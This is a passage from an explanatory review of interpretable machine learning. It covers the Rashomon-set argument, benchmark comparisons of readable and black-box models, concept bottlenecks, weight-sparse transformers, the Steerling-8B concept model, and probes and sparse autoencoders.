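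Rudin's example, also discussed in Grote and Buchholz's *Shaking up the dogma*, was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin proposed replacing it with three rules that rely mainly on age and the number of past crimes, and reported that they were as accurate as COMPAS. This suggests that the complexity of COMPAS doesn't benefit the people it affects, though it doesn't show that either model is accurate enough to use in court.

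### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin and colleagues use Breiman's Rashomon effect to argue against the Occam dilemma. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models *f* in a class whose training loss *L* is within a margin θ of the best model's:

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + θ

If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and the margin is two percentage points, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 22%.

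Semenova and colleagues begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 459 has about a 99% chance of including at least one, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.01. They calculate a slightly larger number, 526 out of 100,000, because they also allow for training data that happen to be misleading. The simple class needs 5,156 members if only 0.1% of the models are good, and 104 if 5% are.

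Real simple models are not a random sample, so the more general argument uses distances between models:

1. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much their predictions differ.
2. Assume also that the loss changes smoothly, so that two models δ apart differ in loss by at most *K*δ, for some constant *K*.
3. Take a complex model whose loss is below the cut-off by at least *K*δ. Every model within δ of it is then also below the cut-off.
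4. At least one of those neighbours is simple, by the first assumption, so a simple model belongs to the Rashomon set.
5. A larger set has room for more such neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Each contains a different simple model, so, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains, a larger set guarantees more of them.

For example, suppose the best loss is 0.200, the margin is 0.020 and *K* is 1, so the cut-off is 0.220. If a complex model has a loss of 0.205 and a simple model lies within 0.010 of it, the simple model's loss is at most 0.215, which is inside the cut-off. If the nearest simple model is 0.050 away, its loss could be as high as 0.255, so it may fall outside the cut-off.

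The argument depends heavily on the first assumption. Whenever *K*δ is no larger than the margin, step 3 can start from the best complex model, so one good simple model exists however small the rest of the set is. A large Rashomon set adds candidates, but it can't make up for simple models that approximate the complex ones badly.

When outcomes are noisy, such approximations can be less exact for the same loss of accuracy. Suppose chance flips a share ρ of yes-or-no outcomes, and a model disagrees with the underlying pattern on a share *d* of cases. Its error is then ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*d*. Without noise, a two-point margin allows a model to disagree with the pattern on up to 2% of cases. If chance flips 30% of the outcomes, the same margin allows up to 5%. In effect, the noise lowers *K* from 1 to 0.4. Rudin adds that noise makes complex models generalise worse, which leads analysts to use smaller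 classes in which a larger share of the models are good.

### What the argument leaves open

The theorems do not guarantee that the simple model is readable. In the random-sample theorem, "simpler" means only that a model comes from a smaller class, and a small class may contain no model that a person would understand. Most of the conditions are also hard to check. The version of the argument about performance on future data depends on a set that nobody can compute.

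Finding the best small tree or rule list can be computationally hard, and standard training methods do not attempt it. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that the ones explicitly optimising for sparse structure take significantly longer to train. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first. If all of them perform about equally well on new data, the Rashomon set may be large, and the harder search is more likely to find an accurate simple model.

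Breiman's objection to inferring causes from models also still holds. If many readable models fit equally well, they may rely on different inputs, and we cannot tell from accuracy alone which one describes the real process. Rudin accepts this and recommends separate methods for studying causes.

### Comparisons on tabular data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an early comparison by Hand, which found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. The last 10% can matter a great deal in medicine or lending, but readable models have improved since then.

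In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (*Business & Information Systems Engineering*, 2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs in all, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. This refutes the claim that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but black boxes could still be somewhat better on average, or much better on particular datasets.

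Researchers from the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp found a more consistent advantage for black boxes on 90 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They counted a model as readable only if it was a tree with at most seven leaves, a rule list with at most seven rules or a linear model with at most seven coefficients. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer and support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. Trees, rule lists and linear models with more than 50 elements also counted as black boxes. On each dataset, they compared the best readable model with the best black box by F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

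The best black box was more accurate on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. The difference was small on most datasets, but the black box was far ahead on a few and the readable model was far ahead on a few others. The average is therefore a poor guide to a new dataset. In *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a popular summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers wrote that on almost 70% of the datasets a readable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. That contradicts their own count, unless they were treating small losses as no loss.

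The study's design probably favoured the black boxes. The researchers did not test additive models, which Rudin considers among the best readable options. They also chose the winners by their scores on the test data, which helped the black boxes because the researchers tested more kinds of them.

Their other results fit the Rashomon argument. The black boxes' advantage was larger on datasets where a straight boundary separated the classes poorly, and smaller where the data were noisy. The researchers also trained readable models to copy the best black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes. This improved the readable models slightly on average, with the gain coming from datasets where the black box had been ahead. They suggest that the black box may have filtered out noise and anomalies before the readable model learned from it.

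In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) measured how readability relates to accuracy. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and the opening of temporary bike lanes. For most types of model, they fitted a version with few parameters, one with many, and one tuned on the training data. They then ranked all the models from most to least readable, first by type and then by number of parameters.

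Among the readable models, less readable ones tended to predict better. The rank correlation between position on the scale and *R*², the study's measure of fit, was 0.36, or 0.38 when Obster and colleagues counted only the tuned models. The evidence that more opaque black boxes predict better was weak, with a correlation of −0.05 among all the black boxes and 0.20 among the tuned ones.

The correlations measure how consistently accuracy rises along the scale, not how much accuracy a city would lose by choosing a readable model. Obster and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is partly subjective and that bicycle counts from four cities may not represent other data. They put randomly chosen days from each year in the test set, so the models had to fill in missing days, which may be easier than forecasting a future year.

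### Tabular foundation models

For most of this debate, boosted trees were the strongest black boxes for tables and usually beat neural networks. That changed with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, and then apply to a new table with little or no further training. *OmniTabBench* (2026) describes TabPFN, an influential early series, as suited to tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Newer models also lead on larger tables in tests by AIMultiple, an industry analyst. AIMultiple scored models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

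| Tables | Foundation models | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 rows, numbers only | LimiX-2: 93.7% | Logistic regression: 91.2% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, numbers and categories | LimiX-2: 85.5% | CatBoost: 83.4% |
| Over 10,000 rows, numbers only | LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5: 99.6% | XGBoost: 97.0% |
| Over 10,000 rows, numbers and categories | LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5: 89.2% | LightGBM: 87.6% |

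CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM are all boosted trees, so most of the table compares one kind of black box with another. The third row also comes from a single yes-or-no dataset about electricity. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, is the only readable model here. It scored 2.5 points lower than LimiX-2 on small numeric tables, which means LimiX-2 put about 28% fewer pairs in the wrong order. On small tables that included categories, logistic regression scored only 77.5%.

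These results have probably reopened a gap, since readable models that only match boosted trees are now one or two points behind the leaders. The gap for the best additive models is less certain because the figures do not include them. The results also count against Rudin's 2025 statement that neural networks had not made a dent in many noisy problems and could not. The Rashomon argument still holds, but its margin is measured from the best available model, so a simple model that was inside the margin may fall outside it when a better model arrives.

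### Images, sound and language

A table of loan applications has columns for income and missed payments, while the inputs in a photograph are the brightness values of individual pixels. An additive model could fit a readable curve to the pixel in row 40 and column 312, but the curve would be useless because that pixel shows fur in one picture and sky in the next. Even a simple edge depends on two neighbouring pixels being different. If pixels are either on or off, this is the exactly-one problem again, which no additive model can solve.

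Sound has the same difficulty, since a single number in a recording gives only the air pressure at one instant. Individual words do have meanings, so a linear model that counts them can often identify a text's topic. But "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so such a model must give them the same score.

A neural network gets around this by computing more useful inputs, layer by layer. Its last layer is often a linear model, which would be readable if its inputs were. But those inputs are learned activations, and the superposition and chance mixing described earlier can make them unreadable. Designers can force the last layer to use named concepts, but somebody has to choose the concepts and the network has to learn to detect them.

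Rudin offers a different explanation based on noise. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so the outcome is not random and there may be fewer equally good models. Rudin puts language in the same category, but that is doubtful for next-word prediction, the main task of language models, because the same opening can continue in many ways. Neural networks dominate this task despite the noise. The first assumption of the Rashomon argument explains this better, because no known short rule list or small additive model comes close to a good language model's predictions.

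### How development shapes the trade-off

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. They contrast this with algorithmic fairness, where researchers have proved that certain statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible. A similar proof would be difficult for interpretability because it has no single precise definition.

They argue that a trade-off is genuine only if it is impossible to have both goods fully and the choice between them is hard, with neither option clearly better overall. Whether these conditions hold depends partly on how people frame the task. A developer who can collect a few meaningful inputs, as in the COMPAS example, may get both goods, in which case the first condition doesn't hold.

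The field's history supports part of this argument. In Rudin's account, statisticians put simple equations ahead of accuracy, while machine-learning researchers pursued accuracy without looking for readable models. Few people tried to build models that were both accurate and readable, so comparisons between the two groups' models were bound to show a trade-off.

Standard comparisons also hold the dataset fixed, so they don't measure how a readable model can help people improve the data. From 2007, Rudin's team worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions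 more accurate.

The benefit depends on whether people can use what they read. Grote and Buchholz cite a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants followed a simple model's predictions more easily but did not make better decisions, and failed to correct its mistakes. Grote and Buchholz caution that participants in such studies are rarely experts and have little time to get used to the model. The New York engineers knew the system well, which may be why reading the model helped them.

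Grote and Buchholz's second way to resolve the dilemma is to show that the choice between accuracy and understanding is not hard. For AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, they think accuracy is clearly more valuable for now, because biologists can check the predicted shapes by experiment and are still far from understanding how proteins fold. This is a good reason to use AlphaFold, but the understanding is still lost. Grote and Buchholz suggest that researchers might later recover some of it by training simpler models to imitate AlphaFold, though they acknowledge nobody has tried this yet and it would probably be difficult.

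## What does it cost to build readability into a neural network?

Where simple readable models perform poorly, as with photographs and text, designers can restrict a neural network during training so that people can read some of its parts. Recent estimates of the resulting penalty for language models differ widely. Researchers at OpenAI needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to match an ordinary model, while the company Guide Labs reported only a small, fixed penalty.

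### Forcing answers through named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. The first part of the network turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for concepts that people chose beforehand. The second part predicts the answer from those scores alone:

input → concept scores → answer

In the original version the second part is linear, so a person can work through it by hand. Suppose a classifier uses two concepts and scores a photograph 0.1 for "webbed feet" and 0.8 for "hooked beak". If the total for "gull" is 2 × webbed + 1.5 × hooked, and the total for "hawk" is −2 × webbed + 2.5 × hooked, the gull gets 1.4 and the hawk 1.8. The classifier answers "hawk", and a birdwatcher can see why. If the bird's webbed feet are under water, the birdwatcher can correct the first score to 1, which changes the totals to 3.2 for the gull and 0 for the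 hawk, and the answer to "gull".

Training reduces two losses. The concept loss measures how far the model's concept scores are from human labels, and the prediction loss measures how far its final answer is from the correct one. Someone therefore has to label both the concepts and the answer for every training example.

The two losses can conflict because a concept score may improve the prediction by carrying information beyond the concept it is named for. For example, the score for "webbed feet" might be 0.91 for gulls and 0.95 for ducks. The second part of the network can use that difference, but a reader sees only "webbed feet" in both cases. Researchers call this leakage. To address it, Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately and gave the second part the correct concept labels instead of the predicted scores.

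The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy, since the second part can't use anything the concepts leave out. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, note that early models with small, hand-labelled concept sets performed significantly worse for this reason. Later developers used vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together and can score how well any phrase matches a photograph. This removed the need for labels and allowed thousands of concepts. Accuracy improved, but a person can hardly check an answer that depends on thousands of scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that users preferred explanations with a handful of concepts.

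Switching off most of the concepts for each photograph makes the list shorter but not necessarily correct. Suppose 10 of 200 concepts apply to a photograph, and the model activates 10, of which only 2 are right. It has wrongly activated 8 concepts and missed 8 others, so 184 of its 200 yes-or-no judgements (92%) are correct, even though 80% of the concepts it activates are wrong.

Panousis and Marcos propose a measure called Clarity, which combines the accuracy of the final answer, the share of concepts that stay inactive, and the share of active concepts that apply. In their tests, high accuracy often meant fewer correct concepts, and methods with similar accuracy differed markedly in how many of their concepts were right. Clarity also tracked people's trust in the models more closely than standard measures did. A larger concept set gives a network more ways to reach the right answer for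 reasons other than those it displays.

Some designers add a side channel for information the concepts leave out. That information is then less likely to leak into the concept values, but part of the prediction bypasses the concepts.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an early attempt from 2022, Elhage and colleagues changed the structure of language models instead of prescribing concepts. They replaced activation functions such as the ReLU with the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, the input's exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole layer. In a layer of two neurons with inputs of 4 and 1, the outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05. Strong neurons thus suppress weak ones, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*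 (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the result as a larger share of neurons that respond to a single concept, with no loss in language modelling.

A network's computation isn't readable if each neuron connects to thousands of others, even if the individual neurons are readable. To restrict these connections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

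The training procedure enforces the limit on nonzero weights at every step. An ordinary optimiser first updates all the weights. The procedure then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two weights and an update leaves it with 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, the last two become zero. The optimiser still calculates gradients for them, so either can return if a later update makes it larger in absolute value than one of the weights that were kept. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually lowers the number allowed. A milder rule also limits activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

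Sparsity removes much of the freedom, described in earlier sections, to rotate a code. A neuron that reads only the first of two coordinates has the weights (1, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71), which uses two connections instead of one. A sparse network has few connections, so using an extra one here leaves fewer for other computations. Training therefore favors aligning features with individual neurons and with individual coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels.

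### From a whole network to a small circuit

To test whether the sparse models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and channels, joined by edges, which are the nonzero weights.

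Their pruning method gives every node an on-off switch. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. A second round of training keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of active nodes. Because a switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

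One task is to close a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The opening token contains either a double or a single quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive for both, and so works as a quote detector. A second neuron becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Both neurons write their values to the residual stream, where later layers can read them.
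3. When the string is due to end, an attention head in a later layer looks back over the earlier tokens. It compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one, and the quote detector supplies the key. The opening quotation mark therefore gets most of the attention.
4. The head copies a value from the token it attends to, and that value comes from the second neuron. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one a single mark.

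Suppose, for illustration, that the match between query and key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax gives the opening mark a weight of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 9), or about 0.94. If the stored value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark, and 0 for every other token, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94.

Understanding a second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict some of the model's mistakes. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. They therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. As they expected, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused errors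 too. The long lists also caused errors in dense models (models without the restriction on weights) of similar ability, so the weakness was not specific to sparse training.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well, when compared at equal loss on the tasks. The researchers found that the model could still do each task when they switched off everything outside that task's circuit, and that performance fell severely when they switched off only the circuit.

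These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for looking simple. They analysed them by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. The quote circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit is much less tidy, with 283 connections for its six main channels and another 1,217 for parts that the explanation leaves out. For harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other work, although much less than in dense models. This may be partly because a little superposition is useful, and partly because the models are too narrow. Their layers have thousands of units, while sparse autoencoders can have millions.

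### Why sparse training is so expensive

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Some of this is waste that better methods might remove. Many neurons permanently stop activating during training, and the procedure probably explores the possible patterns of connections inefficiently. The optimiser also keeps gradients and running averages for every weight that could be used, although the final model uses few of them.

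Gao and colleagues expect that networks with irregularly scattered nonzero weights will never be nearly as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way.

Widening the layers while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes a model both more capable and easier to interpret, since there are more ways to place the same number of connections. Setting more weights to zero at a fixed width makes it easier to interpret but less capable. The researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

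### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a single weight has a short explanation that holds across all the text a model processes. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which proposed up to 100 small Python functions as rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered mainly around words for speech such as "called" and "shouted".

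They tested a rule by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.0008 of that, a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply might undo 0.0002, an inverse recovery of 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse recovery, which here is 0.8, and a rule needs at least 0.75 to pass. A rule that always applied would score perfectly, so a rule may cover no more than half of all positions.

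The first column below gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules. The second gives the share that passed on new text. The third counts only weights that passed reliably over ten further samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
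| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models from a 2026 study by Drori allow the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. The sparse model is ahead by a factor of 1.6 on the original text and 6.4 on the strictest test. Many of the rules for dense models evidently described the passages more than the weights.

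Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable explanation. The explained share rises to about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects, so part of the failure comes from weights that hardly matter. Each reliable explanation is only a rule for when a weight matters, and doesn't describe what the weight contributes to the computation.

About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero, so its dense counterpart has roughly 50 times as many nonzero weights. If the sampled rates hold throughout both models, the dense model has about eight times as many explainable weights as the sparse one, but more than 50 times as many unexplained ones. Sparse training therefore helps largely because it leaves fewer weights to explain.

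### A concept library for a language model

Guide Labs returned to concept bottlenecks and applied them on a much larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model: it learns to fill in hidden tokens and can do so in any order within a block of 64, instead of always writing from left to right.

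The model needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text, and none existed. The team had a language model attach short tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 500 million tags. They then grouped the tags and removed poor groups and duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts, covering topics as well as properties such as tone. A smaller trained network used these concepts to label the whole training set of more than a trillion tokens.

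The labels apply to passages, not individual tokens. During training, the model gives each token a probability for each concept. The concept loss combines each concept's token probabilities into the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage, then compares the result with the passage's label. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for a concept, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64.

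The concepts enter the model at a single point. A transformer with 32 layers processes the text in the usual way and produces a final activation *h* for each position. In an ordinary model, *h* goes straight to the output head, which scores the possible tokens. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

Here *k* is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and *u* is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output head is linear, the score of a token *y* splits the same way, where *W*ᵧ is the head's row of weights for that token:

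score of *y* = *k* · *W*ᵧ + *u* · *W*ᵧ + ε · *W*ᵧ

Each of the first two terms splits further into one contribution per concept, so a user can list the concepts that raised or lowered any token's score. In the later stages of training, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time. That is fewer than the full library contains, but the list can still be long.

The three parts always add up exactly to *h*, even if the concepts are meaningless, because ε is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*. Training has to make the split informative. Besides the concept loss, one loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and another discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual at random, so that the model can't depend on it completely, and often replaces the predicted named concepts with the correct ones to limit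 leakage. When those replacements were phased out early in a smaller model, an automated judge's rating of how well concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the replacements continued.

### How large the fixed penalty is

An earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), compared models with and without a concept module at three sizes. On logarithmic scales, the curves of loss against compute were almost parallel, with slightly higher loss for the concept models. Ismail and colleagues described interpretability as a "fixed tax".

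A fixed vertical gap on such a graph means that the loss is higher by a constant percentage. Even a small percentage can take a lot of compute to make up, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the 2026 study, the best loss of the ordinary left-to-right models was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060, so undoing a hypothetical 2% increase in loss would take 1.02^(1/0.060), or about 1.39, times the compute.

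Madsen and colleagues fitted the curves more carefully for left-to-right and diffusion models. Adding the concept module changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. The curve looks steeper with the module because the smallest concept models are at an unusual disadvantage. The library is the same size for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the transformer has 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The researchers reasonably don't rely on the steeper curve as evidence that concept models improve faster and the penalty shrinks.

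The evidence for a fixed penalty also covers a narrower range than the study's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The compute budgets listed for the small concept models differ by a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B then used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The forecast was fairly good, but it compares concept models only with each other. Measuring the penalty at full size would require training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data in the same way.

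At that size, the available comparison is with other developers' models. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the basic models and on six benchmarks, some of them different, for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Basic version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
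| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that the basic Steerling-8B model comes within about 10% of these peers on average, although the peers used 2 to 16 times more compute. It beats two of them and trails OLMo 2 by almost 16 points. The instruction version scores about 26% below the average for the peers' instruction versions.

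Differences in compute, data and training all affect these scores, so the gap does not measure how much readability lowers performance. Some of the gap came from ordinary mistakes. The team hid too many tokens late in the main training run, which lowered scores on general knowledge, and included little mathematics and code. A shorter second stage of training recovered much of the loss.

### How much the named concepts explain

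On text it had not seen, 87.6% of the base model's output came through the concept module and 12.4% through the residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model, had put the concept module's share at "over 84%". In the instruction version, that share was 89.3%.

These percentages combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't measure how much of a prediction people can read from the library. The unnamed group is three times as large and is trained to capture everything the named concepts leave out. The named concepts could account for most of the 87.6% or only a little of it.

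The calculation also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. If named concepts add 3 to a token's score, unnamed concepts subtract 2, and the residual adds 0.5, the module's share is (3 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 0.5), or 91%. But the final score is 1.5, and the residual contributes a third of it.

Unnamed concepts may still be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies them by finding the words whose scores each one raises most. This is post-hoc interpretation, with the advantage that the directions are already part of the model. To save memory, Guide Labs restricted the 101,196 unnamed directions to a space of 256 dimensions, which crowds them together and forces their typical overlap to be at least about 0.06.

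By the definition used in earlier sections, the module has superposition, since it has nearly 135,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Madsen and colleagues write that it avoids superposition because every concept has its own direction, but this only removes the need to search for the directions. Because these directions overlap, subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the output raised the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints", and the team had to add a ReLU to block this.

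Guide Labs trained a model with 1.5 billion transformer parameters without the residual side channel, and its loss stayed higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the correct ending from four options, it scored about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half its advantage over chance. But when Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished Steerling-8B, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. A possible explanation is that the residual helps the model learn, while randomly dropping it during training prepares the model to work without it later. Training with a strict bottleneck still hurt performance, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

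Adding a concept's direction to the model's activations tests whether the concept does what its name suggests. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to these additions. After this training, adding a direction expressed the concept more strongly than describing it in the earlier version's prompt had, but the writing was worse. On scales from 0 to 2, an automated judge gave the text 1.25 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for prompting.

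Even if every concept were named and accurate, the 32 layers before the module would remain opaque. The module can show that a legal concept raised the score of the word "liable", but not how the transformer identified the passage as being about law or combined the facts in the prompt. Another tool in Steerling-8B estimates which prompt words mattered, but it doesn't show what the model did with them. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

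### Different parts, different prices

The two estimates differ widely mainly because the designs make different parts of the network readable. Sparse training restricts nearly every connection in every layer. Steerling-8B adds a readable step at the end and leaves about 96% of its parameters in an ordinary dense network, which can use superposition as freely as any other. Even in the readable step, the unnamed concepts and the residual let the model keep information that the library doesn't cover.

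When a sparse model predicts a closing quotation mark, a researcher can trace the type of mark from the opening token through two neurons and an attention head to the prediction. Steerling-8B might attribute the same prediction to a concept such as Python programming. That would help someone who wants to know what subject influenced the output, but it would not explain how the model matched the closing mark to the opening one.

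The estimates also measure the penalty for readability in different units. OpenAI's figure is the extra compute needed for equal ability, while Guide Labs' benchmark comparison gives the difference in scores against models that had more compute. Converting one into the other would require training matched models. A sparse network has to do all its computation with few connections, so its penalty should depend heavily on how sparse it is. The penalty for a concept module depends more on how much information can bypass the named concepts, as the experiment without a residual suggests.

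Gao and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of sparse circuits without needing a sparse model that is good enough to use. They trained a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The dense model stays fast and opaque, and the sparse one serves as an explanation of it. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

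## How do researchers recover structure from an opaque network?

Post-hoc methods look for features in networks that ordinary training has already produced. Shi and colleagues sort these methods into four families by what each tries to recover.

| Family | Starting material | What researchers train | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | activations, with labels for a named property | a small classifier | a way to read that property |
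| Sparse autoencoders | activations without labels | a wide network that rebuilds them | a dictionary of directions |
| Transcoders | inputs and outputs of one part of a layer | a wide network that imitates that part | a readable substitute for it |
| Parameter decomposition | the weights, and text to run through the network | pieces that add up to the weights | a list of the pieces each input needs |

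### Probes

A probe tests for a property that the researcher already has in mind. To look for "this text is French", researchers collect texts, label each as French or not, record the activation *h* that the network produces for each one, and fit a simple classifier to the results. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the bias *b* until French texts score high and other texts score low. The network itself doesn't change.

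In the earlier two-neuron example, a 45-degree rotation hid the French feature. Training a probe on the rotated activations, with labels for which texts are French, could produce the weights (0.71, 0.71) without a search through possible rotations. The French text, with activation (2.12, 2.12), then scores 3, and the text about food, with activation (−0.71, 0.71), scores 0.

Barez and colleagues say this work peaked in 2016–2019, when researchers used probes to catalogue information such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Researchers later also studied where in a layer a property is stored. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to a few neurons and tested more than a hundred properties in the Pythia language models. In the middle layers, some individual neurons were each enough to detect French. Removing such a neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million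 parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

In early layers, neurons that responded to a compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations. This is what we would expect from superposition, though the researchers did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

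Probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output. Makelov and colleagues did so with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They found a direction for each relevant attribute by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for prompts with that attribute. Editing the activation along two of these directions had much the same effect as inserting the activation from a different prompt, so the directions affected the answer.

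That test was possible because earlier work had already established which attributes mattered, but nobody has a list of the relevant attributes for most of what a language model does.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate features without labels. Instead of a narrow bottleneck, it has a middle layer much wider than its input, and it keeps most of that layer at zero. It has two steps:

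*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

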